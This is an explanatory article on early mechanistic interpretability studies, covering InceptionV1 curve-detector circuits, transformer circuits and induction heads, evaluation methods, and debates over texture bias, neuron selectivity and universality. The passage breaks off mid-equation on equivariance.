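# Early circuit studies of vision and language networks: what they found and what has held up

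## What does it mean to reverse-engineer a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by working out the computations its weights perform. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A typical image classifier of the 2010s has several million, and a large language model has hundreds of billions. People choose the network's layout and training procedure, but nobody chooses the individual weights or writes down the method the finished network uses to turn an input into an output. Between 2020 and 2023, a small number of researchers, many of them at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research, analysed trained networks and described parts of them as readable algorithms.

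In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared reverse-engineering a neural network to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared the network's weights to the compiled program and its architecture to the processor that runs it. The activations, which are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, correspond to the contents of memory while the program runs. A single neuron, or a fixed combination of neurons, corresponds to a variable.

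A weight of 0.8 between two neurons cannot be understood until someone has found out what each neuron responds to, just as a line of code such as y = x + 5 cannot be understood without knowing what x and y stand for. This makes reverse-engineering a network difficult, but the comparison with code also gives a reason for optimism. There are more possible small photographs than anyone could ever test, yet the weights are a finite description of what the network does with all of them.

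### Neurons, convolutions and InceptionV1

A neuron in an artificial network is a short piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and replaces any negative total with zero:

a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation, and researchers say the neuron "fires" when a is well above zero. Inputs with positive weights excite the neuron, and those with negative weights inhibit it. The ReLU step is necessary because without it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

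Image networks also use convolutions, which apply the same weights at every position in the image. A neuron that responds to a vertical edge in the top left corner therefore has an identical copy at every other position, and researchers count all the copies as one neuron. In a 5×5 convolution, an earlier neuron connects to a later one through 25 weights, one for each relative position. Researchers can draw these weights as a 5×5 grid, with bright squares where the earlier neuron excites the later one and dark squares where it inhibits it.

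Most of the early vision work concerns a single network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Google researchers built it to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into a thousand categories, more than a hundred of which are breeds of dog. According to Distill, the online journal that published the vision studies, the network has around 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one.

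### Features, circuits and a worked example

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a neuron or as a direction in a layer's activations. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 times the first neuron plus 0.8 times the second. Researchers have never fully agreed on the definition of a feature. Olah noted that a definition limited to properties a person can name would exclude any that humans do not understand, while one that allowed any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures such as "car or cat". A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, adds a causal condition, requiring that a feature's activity both predict the presence of some concept and influence what the network does about it.

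A circuit is a set of components in a network, together with the connections between them, that carries out one identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats features as the components and the weights between them as the connections. Later work on language models often divides the network more coarsely, treating a whole attention head (explained below) as one component.

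An invented example shows what it means to read an algorithm off weights. Suppose one neuron, with activation V, responds to vertical edges, and another, with activation H, responds to horizontal edges. Both feed a third neuron with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so its activation is C = ReLU(V + H − 1).

| V | H | V + H − 1 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
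| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

C fires only when both edges are present, so it computes a logical AND. A vertical and a horizontal edge at the same place usually form a corner, so C is a plausible corner detector. If this reading is right, raising the bias from −1 to 0 should turn the AND into an OR, with C firing for either edge alone. Olah and colleagues based their case for the scientific standing of circuits on such predictions: anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, and can turn out to be wrong.

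The weights also show that C can fire when there is no corner. If a very sharp vertical edge drives V up to 2 while H stays at 0, C fires with strength 1. Someone who only watched the neuron respond to ordinary photographs might never see this. Real neurons are harder to interpret because they have hundreds of inputs spread over many positions. Any interpretation also depends on labeling those inputs correctly. If V actually detected tree trunks, the arithmetic would be the same, but calling C a corner detector would be wrong.

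### The layout of a transformer

The later circuit studies examined transformer language models. These models receive text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predict the next token at each position.

The first step, the embedding, turns every token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum that every later layer reads from and adds to. There is one such stream for each position in the text. If h₀ is the embedding, then after L layers the stream holds

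h = h₀ + (attention output₁ + MLP output₁) + … + (attention output_L + MLP output_L)

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. For reverse engineering the plus signs are what counts. Since the final vector is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to it. (Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, a step that such analyses usually fold into the neighbouring weights.)

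Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head divides its attention among the current token and all earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1. It then mixes information from those positions in proportion to their shares and adds the result to the stream at the current position. One set of weights, called the QK circuit, controls which tokens the head draws on, and a separate set, the OV circuit, controls what it copies from them. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs add up. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

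The second part of the layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of neurons much like those described above, though many models use a smoother function instead of the ReLU. It works on each position separately, so it can transform what is already in the stream at that position but cannot move in information from other positions.

After the last layer, the unembedding converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. Training lowers the loss, which for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred.

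### Four tools and a yardstick

To interpret a network's weights, researchers need to know what the neurons they connect respond to, which takes experiments. Feature visualisation produces an artificial image that makes a chosen neuron fire strongly. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the neuron, adjusts the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats. Without constraints, the process produces fine-grained noise, so researchers penalise such patterns or shift and rotate the image slightly between steps. The evidence is causal, since whatever appears in the image is there because it helped to raise the activation, but it can still mislead. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that set out the method, describes an InceptionV1 neuron whose image seemed to show the top of a dog's head. When the procedure had to produce several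 dissimilar images for the same neuron, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better description.

The simpler check uses dataset examples. Researchers run the network on a large collection of real images and look at the ones that make the neuron fire most, and at some that make it fire moderately. For the supposed dog-head neuron, these included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. This evidence is correlational, so if every dog in the collection stood on grass, a grass detector would look like a dog detector. But dataset examples show how the neuron responds to the inputs it normally receives, which artificial images cannot, and they may reveal a second kind of input that also activates it.

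Neither tool shows what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output. Ablation tests this directly by removing a component and measuring how the network's behaviour changes, which gives causal evidence. The main choice is what to substitute for the component's output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, object that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on the removed component's average output. They substitute its average over a set of reference inputs, which removes information that varies among those inputs and keeps what they share. The result therefore depends on the choice of reference inputs. A small effect is also ambiguous, because another component may compensate for the missing one.

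Activation patching is more selective. It uses two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on both, then reruns it on the first, replacing one attention head's output with that head's output from the second run. If the prediction moves from Paris towards Rome, that head carried information about the country. This too is causal evidence, and it is specific to the difference between the two sentences. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the first uses of the technique on neural networks to two groups in 2020, one led by Jesse Vig and the other by Atticus Geiger.

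Researchers can test a candidate circuit assembled from such experiments as a whole. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit C, run without the rest of the network M, reproduces the full network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues measure it as |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average score on the task and a smaller gap is better. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists two other tests, completeness (the circuit includes every component that the model uses for the task) and minimality (it includes no components that the task does not need).

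### Saliency maps, probes and the origin of the name

Around 2020, the usual way to explain an image classifier was a saliency map, which colours each pixel of an image by how strongly it influences the output. The map shows which pixels are influential but not what the network computes from them, and it applies only to that image and very similar ones. Barez and colleagues also point to evidence that some saliency methods are insensitive to the network's parameters, which is a problem for methods meant to explain the network.

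Language researchers more often used probing, in which they trained a small classifier to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that, without proper controls, many probes even seemed to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones. A probe can still be a useful first step towards a causal claim if the researcher then alters the activations along the direction the probe found and observes the effect on the output.

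Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the term first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that Olah and others at OpenAI published in Distill from March 2020 to April 2021. The approach was new in computer vision but much less so in language research, where people had been examining neurons, attention patterns and internal representations since about 2016. Some of them resented seeing their methods return under another name. People now use the term more loosely, for any inspection of a model's internals, for the output of a particular research community, or for interpretability in general. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the analysis must examine a model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them.

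The landmark studies of the early period, in order:

- **March 2020:** Olah and colleagues publish *Zoom In*, with three claims about features, circuits and their recurrence across networks.
- **2020:** *Curve Detectors*, also in Distill, examines one family of InceptionV1 neurons in detail.
- **2021:** Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, in *Curve Circuits*, read a curve-detection algorithm off the weights and rebuild it by hand.
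- **December 2021:** Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineer transformers of one and two layers and describe induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.
- **March 2022:** Catherine Olsson and colleagues, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, explore the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's improvement at prediction from what it has read in the current text.
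- **November 2022:** Wang and colleagues trace a circuit of 26 attention heads with which GPT-2 small works out which of two names should complete a sentence.
- **January 2023:** Neel Nanda and colleagues find that a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, has learned a method based on trigonometry.

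## Why study single neurons and weights at all?

Most interpretability research before 2020 looked for a simple account of a whole network's behaviour. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed starting at the other end, with single neurons and even single weights, and spending thousands of hours on them if necessary. They defended the proposal with three claims, which they called speculative. Written out with the conclusion they lead to, the claims form this argument:

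1. Trained networks contain meaningful features, which researchers can study and understand rigorously.
2. Weights connect the features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This is the universality claim.
4. So a general science of circuits is possible, in which findings about one network carry over to others.

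The second premise depends on the first, because weights are readable only between neurons that someone already understands. Olah and colleagues say the research could continue without the third, universality, but findings about one network would no longer apply to others. They compare this to a world in which every species' cells had entirely different organelles. Biologists there would probably stop studying cells in general and focus on a few important species. Circuits researchers would likewise have to pick a handful of networks that matter to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. If universality held in its strongest form, they could instead compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up its entries in each new network. In intermediate cases, some lessons would transfer and people would have to learn others afresh.

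The three claims don't establish that a network's overall behaviour can be broken down into circuits. Each circuit is a tiny part of the network, so understanding many of them explains the overall behaviour only if it can be broken down this way. Olah and colleagues think it can, given enough effort, but *Zoom In* doesn't demonstrate it.

### The comparison with cell biology

Olah and colleagues modeled their three claims on an early statement of cell theory. In 1839 the physiologist Theodor Schwann proposed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both an entity in its own right and a building block of organisms, and that new cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two of Schwann's claims, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues conclude that a strong claim can be worth stating even if it may turn out to be false.

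They also use the history of the microscope to defend qualitative work. By their account, scientists took little interest in microscopes for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Hooke's discovery changed biology even though it involved almost no measurement. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks qualitative results cannot be science, but it doesn't show that a particular set of drawings is accurate.

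*Zoom In* needed a standard of evidence for its claims, but interpretability had no agreed one in 2020. Researchers from machine learning tended to want a benchmark for scoring interpretability methods, and those from human-computer interaction wanted studies of whether explanations help users. Both approaches test whether a method is useful, but Olah and colleagues wanted to know whether its findings are true. They suggested studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making empirical claims about it that observation could refute.

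Such claims are hard to make about an entire network, which is too complicated for simple statements to hold without exception. They are much easier to make about a circuit of a dozen neurons, because researchers can check them by editing the circuit's weights. For the smallest circuits, such as the invented corner detector, researchers can predict the result of an edit with arithmetic. However, each claim covers only a very small part of the network.

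### Do image networks recognise only textures?

Many researchers doubted the first premise. A common view was that image classifiers recognise textures and make little use of shape. If so, a "dog head detector" would really be a fur detector.

The best-known evidence came from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and had people and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify them. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while a network with the InceptionV1 design chose it 31.2% of the time. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that uses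 only patches of 33 by 33 pixels and ignores where they lie in the image. The correct label was still among its top five guesses for 87.6% of images, so a network evidently does not need an object's overall shape to do well on ImageNet.

These experiments measured the network's final output, but the first premise is about what the neurons inside it represent. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) froze trained networks, showed them the same kind of mixed images, and trained probes to read either shape or texture from a layer's activations. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image network, the probes identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%, where chance was 6.25%. In ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, they did better on texture (80.9%) than on shape (66.2%). In both networks,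 shape became harder to read in later layers. So these networks compute a good deal of information about shape and discard some of it before the output, though probes cannot show how much of it the networks use.

Hermann and colleagues also found that the preference for texture came largely from the training images. When they distorted colours, added blur and noise, cropped less severely and trained longer, ResNet-50's share of shape-based answers rose from 19.5% to 62.2%.

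The objection has since weakened further. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that in the 2018 images the misleading texture filled the background as well as the object, and that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. They removed one cue at a time, rather than setting two against each other, and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a coarse grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys an object's outline but leaves its parts recognisable. With a finer grid, which breaks up the parts as well, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. (Shuffling also creates false edges between tiles, which may account for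 some of the loss.) This network relied mostly on local shape, meaning contours and small parts, which is what curve detectors respond to. The result gives less support to the claim that networks represent whole objects.

### Are meaningful neurons special, and does the network need them?

A second objection was that although some neurons look meaningful, this may tell us nothing about the network. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had reported that single neurons in the later layers were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. This would be a problem even for someone who defines features as directions. If a random direction looks as meaningful as any other, then looking meaningful is poor evidence that the network uses it.

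In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether individual neurons match human concepts, using a large set of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. They counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if the regions where it fired strongly overlapped enough with the labelled regions. They then applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 neurons in AlexNet, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer carries the same information, and a network with suitably adjusted weights would give identical answers. But the rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct concept detectors, so individual neurons in this network lined up with human concepts far more often than random mixtures of them did. The required overlap was only 4% of the combined area, so even a loose match could count as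 a detector, but the comparison between the two layers does not depend much on the threshold.

They might still be unimportant. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each neuron a score for class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that fires only for cats scores 1. Morcos and colleagues found that in networks trained on ordinary photographs, ablating highly selective neurons did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the more selective neurons mattered slightly less.

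Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, explained much of this by measuring accuracy on each class separately. They removed a neuron that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Such a specialized neuron has little effect on the overall average because most of the classes have no beds in them.

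Ablation is also limited because it disturbs a network that learned to work with the neuron in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore penalised class selectivity during training. They could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 in a network trained on CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, and reducing it in another network, trained on a cut-down version of ImageNet, raised accuracy by more than 2%. So networks can work without class-selective neurons, but a normally trained network may still use the ones it has, as the bed neuron suggests.

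Neither result bears very directly on *Zoom In*, because class selectivity is different from feature detection. A curve detector helps to recognise wheels, cups and snails, so it would score low on this index however reliably it detected curves. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not examine selectivity for features.

### Hand-picked evidence

The criticism of method applied to both of the first two premises. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) list *Zoom In* among studies that base claims solely on visualisations or other qualitative properties. They argue that a vivid picture makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is accurate, and that researchers who select examples by eye can unintentionally pick favourable ones.

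Leavitt and Morcos also object that many hypotheses in the field are too weak to be worth confirming. For example, if curve-selective neurons matter, it should be possible to find some, but finding them is only weak evidence that the network needs them. They suggest two stronger hypotheses that an experiment can decide between. If the network relies on individual neurons, removing curve-selective ones should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. If it spreads the feature over many neurons, removing the right mixture of them should lower accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

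The charge was only partly fair. *Zoom In* does read some circuits off the weights, and its proposed test, editing those weights, is the kind of causal prediction that Leavitt and Morcos ask for. But in March 2020 much of this work was still to be done. For example, Olah and colleagues described a circuit for recognising dog heads but left the weight-editing test of it to a future article. They also acknowledged that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are a serious obstacle to the second premise. If two such neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

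Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people images that strongly excite a neuron in InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would also excite it. Participants were right 82% of the time when shown artificial images from feature visualisation and 92% when shown ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not do significantly better on neurons chosen for their interpretability than on random ones, which is evidence against the suspicion that cherry-picking made the published examples unrepresentative. However, the test was easy because the photographs came from the extremes of each neuron's range, so it provides little evidence about moderate activations, where a second meaning might show up.

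The dispute over standards has continued since the early studies. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that causal and mechanistic work comes closer to what Leavitt and Morcos wanted, with hypotheses that range from weakly to moderately falsifiable. It adds that this work still lacks a stable unit of analysis, interventions with predictable effects and clear criteria for success.

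### Where the universality claim came from

The third premise had a precedent in *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015). Li and colleagues trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet, each from different random starting weights. For every neuron in one network, they looked for the neuron in another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over a large set of images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3. The networks shared a core of features, but each also had neurons without a counterpart. Matches were closest in the first layer and poorest in the fourth. Li and colleagues also found groups of neurons that together covered the same small set of directions in two networks, although the individual neurons did not match one to one. This is a reason to compare networks by directions rather than by single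 neurons.

*Zoom In* claims more than this, since it extends the idea to networks with different designs and tasks, and to circuits as well as features. Olah and colleagues admit that their evidence is anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and one other kind of simple detector in four image networks, and some such low-level features in models trained on photographs of places. They also point out that the earlier work on correlations could mistake different features for the same one, since a detector for fur and a detector for a dog's body would fire on many of the same images. A proper test would identify the same features over several layers of several networks and then check that the same pattern of weights connects them. They had not yet done this, but suspected that universality was probably true.

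### The argument from safety

*Zoom In* presents the study of circuits as a scientific project. When the work moved to language models, researchers at Anthropic added a practical purpose. Elhage and colleagues observe that developers and users keep discovering abilities and faults in large models, sometimes years after training. They suggest that reverse engineering could offer a more systematic way to explain known safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of future models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) repeats the argument. The weights contain the mechanism behind a harmful behaviour even if no test has yet triggered it.

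Both papers present this as a hope, and Elhage and colleagues say they remain very far from fully reverse-engineering a realistic model. Of the three premises, explaining a fault in an existing model requires only meaningful features and readable circuits in that model. Anticipating faults in future models also requires universality, because otherwise lessons from today's networks may not apply to later ones.

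The parts of a network that nobody understands also matter more when the goal is safety. A biologist would be delighted to account for 95% of an organism's cells, but a dangerous mechanism in a network could be in the 5% of weights that nobody has understood. Researchers can delete those weights and measure how much the network's average performance drops, but if the mechanism operates only in rare circumstances, removing it will barely change that average.

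## How does an image network detect a curve?

*Zoom In* uses a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, as its main example of a feature studied closely enough to convince a sceptic. The neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each fires most strongly for curves at a different orientation, so an arch and a bowl excite different neurons. Cammarata and colleagues divided their study of the family into two articles, one on how the neurons behave and one on how the weights produce that behaviour.

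The team chose curves because they fall between accepted and disputed features. Almost everyone agreed that the first layers of image networks detect edges, but many people doubted that later layers detect ears or faces. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and the neurons that detect them are only a few layers away from the pixels, so researchers can trace the whole circuit back to the image. The detectors' existence is still a little surprising, because InceptionV1's training did not directly reward finding curves, which had been difficult for conventional computer vision methods.

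### What would show that a neuron detects curves?

It is fairly easy to show that an image usually contains a curve when one of these neurons fires strongly. The team wanted to establish four further claims:

- The curve itself causes the firing, rather than something that tends to accompany curves.
- The neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- It has no second, unrelated function.
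- The ten neurons together cover every orientation.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about the curve detectors. Each helps rule out a different way the label "curve detector" could be wrong.

| Evidence | Finding | Rival explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Images optimised to excite the neuron show curves | The neuron responds to something that merely accompanies curves |
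| Dataset examples | Photographs that excite it contain curves at the right orientation | It behaves differently on ordinary photographs |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves excite it against various backgrounds | It needs a particular object, colour or texture |
| Joint tuning | As an image rotates, one neuron fades and the next begins to fire | The ten neurons detect ten different things |
| Feature implementation | The weights into the neuron form a method for detecting curves | The weights also implement a second, unrelated detector |
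| Feature use | Later neurons for circles and spirals take input from it | The rest of the network uses its output for something else |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights that people set by hand give similar responses | The explanation of the weights leaves out something essential |

None of these seven methods is specific to curves, and Olah and colleagues recommend them for other features too. They acknowledge that even all seven together could miss a second stimulus that is rare or excites the neurons only weakly.

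### Photographs that excite one neuron

Most of the detailed measurements concern a single neuron, 3b:379. Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the team required the generated images to differ from one another. The same requirement had revealed that a supposed dog-head neuron responded to fur, so it would probably have revealed anything else that 3b:379 responded to as strongly as curves.

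Before the ReLU, the neuron's value averages about −200 across ImageNet, far below the level at which it fires. It fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, since the number of cases falls exponentially as the activation rises. In photographs sampled from the whole range of activations, the strongest responses came from curves that resembled the feature visualisation, and weak ones from curves that were too flat or slightly off-orientation. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative values from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The response therefore declines gradually as the match gets worse.

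Many of the photographs that most strongly activated 3b:379 showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, the team used attribution, which divides a neuron's total input into contributions from the neurons in the previous layer. Each contribution is the earlier neuron's activation multiplied by its weight. The images the team generated from these contributions showed the curves in the photographs.

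Nick Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves at an opposing orientation. The labels separated cleanly by activation, though he had left some images that excited the neuron out of the first two groups. Attribution suggested that many of these contained faint curves. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge because after hundreds of images he was seeing afterimages, and the team suggested that the neuron was better than a person at this task. That conclusion is less secure than the rest because it uses the network's own activations to decide whether the neuron or the labeller was right, and the labeller was one of the study's authors. Several independent labellers would have made a better test.

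### Why the team weighted activations by their strength

The team decided not to report recall, the share of all curves that a detector finds, because it would have depended mainly on images where 3b:379 fired weakly or not at all and the labels were least reliable. Those images are so common that even the small share labelled as curves, some of them in error, outnumbers all the strong activations.

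They instead asked which images account for the neuron's average output. The average, or expected value, is

E[a] = Σ a · p(a)

where p(a) is how often activation a occurs. Each level of activation counts in proportion to both its frequency and its strength. Suppose a neuron is silent in 89% of cases, fires at 20 in 10% of them and fires at 300 in the remaining 1%. Its average is 0.10 × 20 + 0.01 × 300 = 2 + 3 = 5, so the strong activations supply 60% of the average although they occur in only 1% of cases. The measure approximates how much each group of images affects later layers.

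For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the expected value. The team considered this figure conservative because strong activations may matter even more than their size suggests. For example, max pooling passes on only the largest value in a neighbourhood, so weak activations often have no effect.

The other 45% came from images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves of the right orientation. The team attributed this to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. Both explanations are plausible, but the measure cannot distinguish them from a weak second function. The claim that the neurons detect only curves therefore depends more on the experiments with drawn shapes and on the weights than on this measure.

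### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

The team drew curves of varying orientation and curvature, because photographs do not come with these measurements. Some of the drawings raised 3b:379's activation to 24 standard deviations above its ImageNet average. Filling in the shapes or changing their colours made little difference. The neuron responded to curves with a wide range of radii. It responded to more orientations when the curve was tight, which makes geometrical sense because a tight arc turns through more directions than a gentle one, and a full circle includes every direction.

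At the other extreme, a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius, and some straight edges excited the neuron slightly. To test whether it responded to any shape with the right orientation, the team drew angles. The neuron fired when either line of an angle ran along the tangent of its preferred curve, and fired most when the whole angle came closest to that curve. As the team gradually rounded the corner, the response rose at each step. Lines and angles thus seem to excite the neuron because they partly match a curve.

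A tuning curve, a method borrowed from research on animal vision, plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus. *Zoom In* applies the method to a whole family of neurons and calls the result joint tuning. The team took photographs that excited one curve neuron, rotated them, and recorded the responses of all ten neurons in the family. Each neuron's response formed a bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response fell, another's rose. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same shape, since ten unrelated detectors would be unlikely to take over from one another in this way. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* reports a similar experiment, in which many units responded selectively to the curvature of boundaries. Their selectivity approached that of good examples from V4, a middle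 stage of the primate visual system.

### Reading the algorithm from the weights

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in stages. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to a short edge at one orientation and position. Neurons in the second layer combine several of these filters, including pairs that respond to the same edge with light and dark reversed, so their responses depend less on the edge's exact position and which side is brighter. The third layer combines edges into lines and very small curves. The fourth, mixed3a, contains early curve detectors, and the ten curve detectors in mixed3b combine these with line detectors.

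The weights between an early curve detector and a later one form a 5×5 grid. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights trace the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. At each point along the later neuron's preferred curve, early detectors therefore excite it when they detect a small piece of curve running in the right direction. Line detectors contribute in the same way. If the preferred curve is an arch, a horizontal line at the top excites the neuron, as do sloping lines on the two sides. Early curve detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit the neuron along the same path.

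A simplified, invented example shows how this works. The grid below holds the weights from an early arch detector to a later one.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights from an early bowl detector have the same size but the opposite sign, and the later neuron's bias is −1. Suppose each early detector gives 1 for its own curve, 0.4 for a straight line and 0.2 for its own curve upside down. As with the invented corner detector, the output is the ReLU of the weighted responses plus the bias.

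| Shape in the image | From arch detectors | From bowl detectors | Total with bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch through all five weighted squares | 5 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Piece of an arch through B2, B3 and B4 | 3 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Straight line along row B | 1.2 | −1.2 | −1 | 0 |
| Shallow bowl through B2, B3 and B4 | 0.6 | −3 | −3.4 | 0 |

The order matches the photographs, where complete curves gave the strongest responses and curves at opposing orientations gave the most negative values. Without the inhibitory weights, the straight line would give a total of 0.2 and the neuron would fire. The early curve detectors fire weakly for curves turned by 180 degrees, an effect the team called an echo. The detectors in mixed3b do not, probably because inhibition from the opposite orientation cancels the echo.

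InceptionV1's real weights are less tidy. Between mixed3a and mixed3b, the network first compresses its many neurons into a smaller set and then applies the 5×5 convolution. Olah and colleagues approximate the combined effect by multiplying the two sets of weights together, which ignores a ReLU between them. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can hide a connection. Some neurons detect a boundary whether the fine texture lies on its left or its right. Fine texture excites them through one route and inhibits them through another, so the multiplied weights cancel out.

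Researchers also usually examine only the largest weights. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second detector in the weights of the curve neurons, but they did not understand many of the smaller weights. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much of a network's behaviour depends on such weights. The circuit therefore gives strong evidence about what makes the neurons fire strongly for curves, but weaker evidence about whether many small inputs could together make them respond to something else.

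The outgoing weights also fit the label. In the next layer, detectors for large circles combine curve neurons so that they respond to an arch above the centre, a bowl below it and matching curves at the sides. Other neurons reverse this arrangement and respond to curves facing away from the centre. Both patterns would be hard to explain if the ten neurons detected something other than oriented curves.

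### Ten versions of one circuit

To turn the invented arch detector into a detector for a curve that bulges to the right, it is enough to rotate the grid by a quarter turn, so that the positive weights fall in A3, B4, C4, D4 and E3, and to replace each early detector with one whose orientation is a quarter turn further round. The weights in InceptionV1 show approximately this pattern. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call it equivariance, and define it with an equation from group theory:

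f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For the curve neurons, x is an image and f(x) lists the ten activations at one point. On the left side of the equation, g rotates the image around that point, and on the right side it moves each activation to a different place in the list. If the ten preferred orientations were exactly 36 degrees apart, rotating the image by 36 degrees would shift every activation to the neighbouring neuron, but the real neurons satisfy the equation only approximately.

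The corresponding rule for the weights is

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

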